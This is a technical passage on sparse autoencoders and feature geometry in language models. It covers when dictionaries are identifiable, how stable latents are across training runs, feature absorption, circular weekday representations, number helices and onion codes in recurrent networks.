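*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions that rule out such mistakes when every token is a weighted sum of at most $k$ of $m$ directions. Every $2k$ directions must be linearly independent, so that two different sums of this kind never give the same vector. The data must also contain enough tokens from every combination of $k$ features. Then any list of $m$ directions that rebuilds every token exactly, using at most $k$ directions for each, is the original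 list, apart from order and scale.

The proof is short for $k = 1$. Each feature appears alone on some token, so the new list must contain a multiple of its direction. Two features can't use the same entry, because their directions would then be parallel. The $m$ entries therefore match the $m$ features one to one.

For larger $k$, tokens with the same active features determine the subspace that those features span, and a single feature's direction lies where several of these subspaces intersect. For example, the plane for "French" and "city" intersects the plane for "French" and "rail" in the line for "French". If "French" never occurred without "city", no intersection would isolate the line for "French".

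Hillar and Sommer show that $k+1$ random tokens from each combination are enough. For 50,000 features with four active, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ tokens, far more than any training text contains. Without superposition, far fewer can be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results in which roughly $r\log r$ random samples are enough to recover $r$ directions if at most on the order of $\sqrt r$ of them are active. For 4,096 directions, that is about 34,000 samples, ignoring constants.

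Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions closer to practice. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs with unlimited data give approximately the same directions and coefficients, apart from order and sign. Their conditions are low reconstruction error, dense sampling of the data, sufficiently distinct directions, and varied combinations of directions, with no two always occurring together. The directions need to be distinct only within combinations that occur in the data, which is easier to check than a condition on every possible combination.

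Even if every training run learns the same dictionary, the runs may activate different latents on the same tokens. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can do this while reconstructing the data equally well. They changed the TopK SAE to meet their conditions more closely, for example by allowing negative coefficients, and it became more stable and more accurate. But agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for finding the model's own features, and nobody can check whether an SAE has found them without already knowing what they are.

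Some guarantees also apply to SAEs in particular, but they require strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the best solution recovers all the features if they are so rare that two are almost never active at once, and if no two of their directions overlap positively. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves recovery for a training method that adjusts the encoder's biases, provided the data follow a particular statistical model. However, language models' representations typically have many active features, and many concepts in text occur only together with a more general one.

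### Do the same latents come back after retraining?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

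Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable latents that appear in another run.

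Results for GPT-2 are more favourable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on its layer 7, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Chance can't explain the matches, because the best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

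The two studies differ in model, layer, dictionary size and matching rule, so they don't give a single figure for how many latents recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Stability is therefore better evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned than a convincing description is.

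Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. The unstable latents' directions also fell within a subspace that was similar from run to run, which suggests that the SAEs found the same subspace but divided it differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen with definite features by building artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing on average, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all the unstable latents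 in GPT-2.

Too little training is another possible cause. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their latents closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. But more data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 study, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

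High stability doesn't prove that the directions are correct either. In GPT-2, SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of the coefficients had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but they explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. A method can also make the same mistake in every run. In the "code" and "Python" example, if the wrong dictionary is sparser, training favors it regardless of the seed.

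### Splitting, composition and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They compared SAEs of different sizes by inserting latents from a larger one into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction had added information, while one that made it worse mostly repeated information the smaller SAE already had.

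In GPT-2, one SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. Latents of this kind, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Many of the other latents were variants of those in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, which researchers call feature splitting, while others resembled several latents at once.

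The latents in the second group may be combinations. Suppose objects have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every object, but each description uses two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", each description uses only one. The usual penalty is also lower for combined latents. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have the value 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for separate latents and $\sqrt2\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ for a single latent along the diagonal.

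Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to break up such combinations, using the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents as its training data. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It rebuilt the direction for "Albert Einstein" from latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

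These results show that many latents are related to more general ones, but not that GPT-2 lacks a separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Networks short of dimensions may also place the directions of related features close together, as in the toy models. A separate "Einstein" feature could then overlap with "scientist" and look like a combination of more general features.

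Absorption is a clearer failure. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed in the direction of the sum of the two features. The SAE had learned the wrong dictionary, shown in the second row of the table above.

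The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but on "short", a more specific latent for that word activated instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

To test whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the word's first letter. Turning off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent. After they removed the component along the probe's direction from that latent, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the "starts with S" direction on this token, but the SAE had assigned that direction to the "short" latent.

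Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It became more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Unlike splitting, it leaves gaps that are hard to predict. If an SAE has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, a researcher can use both, but a researcher who relies on the "starts with S" latent has no obvious way of knowing that it doesn't fire on "short".

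### Can two networks with the same features look different?

If features are real units, we might expect similar networks to share them. But standard methods for comparing networks use their raw vectors rather than their features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then correlates the two sets of similarities. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related. A third method uses linear regression to predict one network's vectors from the other's.

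Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that all three can give low scores to networks with identical features. Let $z$ be the list of feature values for an input, and let the columns of $A$ and $B$ be the feature directions in two networks. The vectors are then $Az$ and $Bz$. In the first network, the inner product between two inputs is

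$$(Az)^\top(Az') = z^\top(A^\top A)z',$$

so it depends on $A^\top A$, the table of overlaps between feature directions. For uncorrelated features, the RSA and CKA scores are approximately the cosine between the two networks' tables, treated as long lists of numbers.

If both networks have the same $m$ features, with independent random directions in $d$ dimensions, this cosine is about $d/(m+d)$. Two networks with 4,096 dimensions that share all 50,000 of their features would score about 0.08, where identical representations score 1. Two networks with 12,288 dimensions that share only half of their 50,000 features would score higher, at about 0.10. These measures can therefore rank pairs of networks in the wrong order when they are used to find shared features.

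The directions in separately trained networks may not be independent. Roeder and colleagues found that as separately trained models grew, their vectors came closer to being linear transformations of each other. If the relationship were exactly linear, linear regression would predict one network's vectors perfectly from the other's. Correlated features in text could also lead networks to similar arrangements.

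Comparing SAE latents instead of raw vectors removed much of the problem in simulations with known features. Liu and colleagues then tested pretrained vision models, including DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's latents predicted the other's vectors better than the first model's raw vectors did. This is weak evidence for superposition. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct each model's vectors from the other's latents, so we would expect some advantage even without superposition.

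So a low similarity score is poor evidence that two networks have different features. Comparing SAE latents could be more informative, but only if the SAEs divide up both networks' activations in the same way.

### Real units or useful descriptions?

Absorption is the best evidence that models have features current methods miss. The "starts with S" direction affected Gemma's answer for "short" even though the corresponding latent was off. Experiments with artificial data also show that dictionaries can be wrong or unstable even when there is exactly one correct set of features, so instability alone doesn't show that a language model has no definite features.

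Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The choice between one latent for "starts with L" and separate ones for uppercase and lowercase does seem to depend on what a researcher wants to know.

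The best dictionary can also depend on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on random tokens with SAEs trained on tokens chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. Training on the varied tokens produced latents with better descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but training on random tokens gave better reconstructions. This result doesn't settle whether the model has definite features, since one method can be more useful for a given purpose without being more accurate.

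The GPT-2 results suggest that both readings could be right, each about a different part of the same representation. About half of the latents recur in nearly every run, which is hard to explain if the choice of directions is arbitrary. For some of the others, the data may determine only a subspace. It would make sense to ask which directions in that subspace are correct only if the rest of the model processed some of them differently from others.

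Synthetic data could help show how much of the instability comes from the methods. So far, most of these data sets have been much simpler than text. Researchers could build one with known features and realistic frequencies, correlations and hierarchies, then measure how often latents recur and absorption occurs. If the results matched those from language models, flaws in the methods could be enough to explain the instability, even if the models have definite features. If latents were much more stable on the synthetic data, that explanation would be weaker, although the data might still lack something important about real representations.

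Small networks trained on tasks with known rules offer a harder test, because the network develops its own representation. In the Othello experiments, for example, researchers could use the direction for "mine" or "yours" to predict what would happen when they edited the network's representation of the board. For language models, one could take two dictionaries that rebuild the vectors equally well and use each to predict the effects of many edits. Better predictions from one dictionary across a wide range of tasks would favour the view that features are definite, while a result that changed with the task would favour the view that features are relative to a purpose.

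## Which structures do not fit single directions?

The instability of dictionaries could also come from features that have no single direction. An SAE gives each latent one direction, so it needs several latents to cover a feature that fills a plane, as the weekdays seem to. Different training runs can place those latents differently. Researchers have found features arranged in circles, helices and curves, most of which still lie in small subspaces. In one kind of network, they have also found a code that doesn't give each feature its own subspace.

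### When does a feature need more than one dimension?

A plane alone doesn't show that a feature is two-dimensional, because any two one-dimensional features span one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define an irreducible feature. A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its space so that it splits into two parts that are

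- independent, so that the value of one reveals nothing about the other (their example is the latitude and longitude of a place), or
- never active together (their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction).

A point on a circle has the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. These aren't independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1. They aren't sparse either, because both are nonzero at most angles.

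Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. For the second condition, they find the flat slice through the feature's space that has the largest share of values close to it, and that share is the score. "Close" can mean within a tenth of the typical distance from the slice. If seven dog breeds form a simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, a flat slice can contain six of the seven corners, for a score of 86%. Seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle score only 29%, because no line passes close to more than two of them. A category arranged as a simplex therefore fits the one-dimensional picture, with one direction per value, but the circle fits it poorly. A continuous ring would score 22%, so this measure barely distinguishes a ring from seven points on it.

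Engels and colleagues then adapt the superposition hypothesis. The original version has one number $f_i$ and one direction $w_i$ per feature. In theirs, a feature can have several numbers:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\,w_i \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad h = \sum_i V_i\,\mathbf{f}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a short list of numbers, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the feature's subspace. Different features have nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the rest of the hypothesis stays the same. Token representations still lie in a union of subspaces, but these subspaces are slightly larger. For example, a token with three one-dimensional features and a two-dimensional weekday feature would lie in a subspace with five dimensions instead of four.

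Engels and colleagues, like Olah, regard multi-dimensional features as linear because each one lies in a small subspace. They dispute only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

### Circles for days and months

To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues looked for clusters of SAE latents with similar directions, which may indicate such a feature. If an SAE had just two latents for a plane, both would have to be active at most points on a circle in it. The sparsity penalty favours using many latents, each covering a short stretch of the circle, so neighbouring latents have similar directions.

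Engels and colleagues clustered the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the cosines between their directions. They then rebuilt token representations from one cluster at a time and examined the shapes. In both models, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which changed the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

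Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method missed them.

To test whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months, researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

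For the intervention, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the weekday token's representation to a point on a circle. They moved that point to a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation with one from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane they had found with the SAE had about four-fifths as large an effect as using a probe trained for the purpose. When they applied both to layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, but the trained probe had almost no effect.

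These edits show that the position in the plane is enough to determine which day the model starts from, but not that the model adds two days by turning the vector. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026) which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

### A ring or seven points?

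Engels and colleagues found some evidence in Mistral that points between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday circle are also meaningful, as they would be if the circle were a continuous scale of time. Monday's representation was slightly closer to Sunday's in "very early on Monday" and slightly closer to Tuesday's in "very late on Monday".

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in more detail, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the representations of each weekday over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. At layer 2, they moved the weekday's representation along this curve in equal steps and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes, but they changed the representation at layer 28, close to the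 output, where few layers remain to amplify or suppress a difference.

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, or how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the representation at layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended towards the centre of the ring and outside it, like the spokes of a wheel. Vectors from real text tend to lie where sensitivity is low, so the pattern suggests seven separate states.

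But the contrast is large only for changes along the ring, where the sensitivity between weekdays was 3.7 times that at the weekdays in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Across all directions combined, it was only 12%, 30% and 1% higher, respectively. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the vectors a model normally produces. Their search for text that would fill the gaps provides better evidence.

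The first test used sentences that gave an hour and a day. If the ring were a scale of time with each weekday's average at midday, the last hours of Monday should lie almost halfway to Tuesday. Neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart, so the last hours of a day should lie nearly 22° to 30° from that day's average. The largest shift was 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The weekday plane contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours.

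The model also didn't seem to use the small shifts. Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's representation halfway to that of a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large change along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

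Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps between spokes either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation at the full stop stayed near the spoke of one day or the other. These two groups were clearly separate for days two or three apart, but the spokes of neighbouring days were too close together to tell whether the groups were separate. When the sentence favoured neither day, the vector was 21% to 27% shorter along the spoke than when the sentence was definite about the day. This fits the idea that length represents intensity, with a less certain day having a shorter vector.

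In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text ending in a weekday, the vectors for any one day were widely scattered, and many lay between the spokes. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removed any shift that the context applies to all seven days equally, which is the kind of shift that interference from other active features would produce. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters with empty gaps between them.

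These results make it unlikely that the ring represents continuous time, but the days still lie in a plane and in order. If nothing meaningful lies between the weekdays, one can describe them more simply as seven one-dimensional features that rarely occur together and have overlapping directions. Engels and colleagues' measure would still give them a low score, because it only considers splits into perpendicular parts. Whether the weekday circle refutes one-dimensional features therefore depends on whether one allows features to overlap, as the superposition hypothesis does. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the result may not carry over to features with a continuous range of values, since weekdays are discrete.

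### Helices and curves

Numbers have many more values than weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the integers from 0 to 99. They modelled the representation of a number $a$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions whose weights are

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

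The first weight places the numbers along a line, and each pair places them on a circle. On the circle with $T = 10$, for example, 27 and 37 share a position because they have the same last digit. With one circle, the line and circle together make an ordinary helix. With four, there are nine weights, so the numbers lie in a subspace with at most nine dimensions. (In fact it has at most eight, because the sine for $T = 2$ is zero for every integer.)

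To test their fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number, inserted the fitted vector for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose.

| Inserted vector | Addition | Multiplication by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full original representation | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix fit | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
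| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition, and more than the same number of principal components do. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order does not, so the formula is probably not flexible enough to fit any data. The helix does worse than the principal components on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, so number representations probably contain more than a helix.

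Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles. On the circle for last digits, each unit is 36°. To add 27 and 35, the model would add 252° and 180° to get 432°, which is the same position as 72°, the digit 2. The cosine of a sum is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, which a linear map can't compute because it requires multiplying the two inputs. In GPT-J, attention heads seem to bring the two helices to the last token, and the feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 do most of the combining.

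Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. That judgment depends on whether the feature is the number itself or the nine weights, as with the vector $(z, z^2)$. The helix fits in a subspace in either case.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer example of why a model might represent numbers along a curve instead of a straight line. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, the line width, and whether the next word still fits.

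The character count is another feature that a linear probe can predict although it has no single direction. After the first layer, a probe could predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 representations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly hurt predictions where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the representation inside it with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line, so editing a subspace is enough to influence this behaviour too.

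Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, and on a straight line neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve also helps with comparing two counts. For points on a unit circle, the inner product is the cosine of the difference between their angles, so it is largest when the angles match. If an attention head first rotates one of the circles, the peak moves to a chosen difference, such as "ten characters left". On a straight line, the inner product is the product of the two values, which does not peak at a particular difference. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one count's curve to align it with another's at different offsets.

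Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that divide up the curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Usually two or three are active at once, and their weighted sum approximates the points in between. The sparse sum therefore still works as a description, but it uses ten features for one number, which makes the calculation harder to follow. The count also doesn't fit the usual assumption that features are rare, because every token in such text has one. Gurnee and colleagues note that this makes the count's subspace less suitable for sharing with other features.

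Researchers call such curves and surfaces feature manifolds. Gupta and colleagues credit Modell and colleagues (2025) with a formal account of how the geometry of representations relates to the structure of the underlying feature. Lee and colleagues list further examples, including a spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA-3 70B. A manifold doesn't have to lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so researchers have to measure how many dimensions each one spans.

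### Why are the days in order?

A sparse sum can contain a direction for each day of the week, but it doesn't specify where those directions should point. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine is 0.62 between neighbours, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. Swapping the directions for Tuesday and Friday would put the days in the wrong order without changing the number of features, their sparsity or the overall set of overlaps.

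In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel (2024) argues that superposition is an incomplete explanation because it does not account for how feature directions are arranged. Suppose a researcher knew what every feature in a layer represents and exactly when it is active, and built a copy of the layer using arbitrary, nearly perpendicular directions. The copy would lack the order of the weekdays and so might be less useful to the rest of the model, even though superposition alone implies that the two layers are equivalent. Giving the researcher the original directions would solve the practical problem, but it would not explain the arrangement, because the directions are just another large table of numbers.

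Mendel finds it more natural to assume that such structure is everywhere than that circles are rare exceptions, because a circle in a plane is unusually easy to spot. He also cites feature splitting and two-dimensional maps of dictionary directions, in which related features appear close together. Feature splitting is weaker evidence because the sparsity penalty can produce it.

One reply is that a list of features could also include how often they occur together. Mendel mentions this possibility, and the work on co-occurrence gives it some support by explaining why months form a circle. On that account, the order reflects statistics of the text, so a full description needs those statistics as well as the sparse sum. Whether later layers use the order is a separate question. They could benefit from it, because rotating the plane by about 103° would move each day of the week to the one two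 days later. A matrix could do the same if the days had seven perpendicular directions, but this would require seven dimensions instead of two.

Mendel also raises the more radical possibility that SAEs could work fairly well even if the sparse sum isn't the best description. For example, the distance between two sentences in the space might reflect how much their meanings differ. Sentences about blue boats would then be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. An SAE might find "blue" and "boat" directions even though the space is organised by distance. Mendel doesn't offer a specific alternative theory, so for now this is a reason to look for one, not evidence that the sparse sum is wrong.

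### Positions stored as magnitudes

Each structure described so far lies in its own subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a structure that doesn't. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it needs in a single vector.

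The smallest networks seem to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs, and to mark its position by the vector's length. Suppose the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a, b, a" then becomes

$$1\,e_a + 0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_a = 1.01\,e_a + 0.1\,e_b.$$

Suppose a network stores the sequence "a, b, a" as $e_a + 0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_a$. The largest term is $e_a$, so the network outputs "a" and subtracts $e_a$. This leaves $0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_a$, so the next output is "b", and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time.

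They tested three explanations by trying to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence. Each figure is the share of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
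| Scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Even the smallest of the networks repeated 95% of sequences perfectly. In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, only the edit based on scales worked. That edit also worked in the large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success alone isn't enough to show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence depends just as much on the failure of the other two edits. Ordinary linear and nonlinear probes for reading the whole sequence at once also failed on the 64-dimensional networks, while probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

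This breaks the rule that a longer vector means a more intense feature. Yet the formula is still a sum of fixed vectors. If we treat "a in first place" and "a in third place" as separate features, their vectors are $e_a$ and $0.01\,e_a$, which are parallel. The edit also adds a fixed vector for each change of symbol at each position. However, each feature no longer has a direction or subspace from which one can read it independently. The earlier example with $h = f_1 + 2f_2$ has the same problem.

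Onion codes suit tasks that need items in a fixed order, because the network can reach only the largest remaining item at each step. Transformers need them less, since their attention blocks can read the vectors of earlier tokens. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such codes could also appear in transformers, where many features have to share limited space, but they didn't test this. Their result refutes the claim that neural networks in general use only linear features, but it doesn't show that language models use nonlinear ones.

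### Words bound to roles

A sum of directions also loses word order. If "actor", "sees" and "chef" each have one direction, "the actor sees the chef" and "the chef sees the actor" have the same sum. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that models solve this with tensor product representations, an older idea from cognitive science. In this scheme, each word, or filler, has a vector $f$, and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector $r$. The model stores the sum of the products $f r^\top$.

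For example, let "actor" be $(3, 1)$ and "chef" be $(1, 2)$, and let the roles be $(1, 0)$ for the subject and $(0, 1)$ for the object. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column of the matrix holds the subject and the second holds the object. Multiplying the matrix by $(1, 0)^\top$ returns the subject, so a linear probe can read it. A further linear map turns the matrix into a vector of $d$ numbers. If every role is only a single number, the result is an onion code, and multiplication can no longer separate the roles.

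Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the formula to the representation of the full stop. The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and more than 90% in three sentence-embedding models. They then used the fitted vectors to calculate how a representation should change when the subject changes. Making these changes to the representations in the three language models had almost the same effects as inserting representations from real sentences.

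Role-filler binding is not a clear exception to the linear representation hypothesis, because each combination, such as "actor as subject", still has a fixed vector, and the sentence's representation is the sum of these vectors. Zhang and McCoy say that their proposal, which they describe as linear in several dimensions, includes the hypothesis and adds structure to it. The added structure is a relation between the directions, in which "actor as subject" and "actor as object" should share a filler vector instead of being two unrelated features.

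Their main results provide little evidence for this sharing. In the editing experiments, the fitted filler vectors had 128 dimensions and the role vectors had four, so the vectors for the 82 words and those for the three roles could be linearly independent. The final linear map can then assign any vector to each combination of word and role. A plain sum of unrelated directions could therefore fit just as well. A better test is whether the formula predicts combinations missing from the data used to fit it, and Zhang and McCoy report that it does in an exploratory experiment. Testing this on sentences with more varied structure would show whether models reuse the same word vectors across roles in ordinary text.
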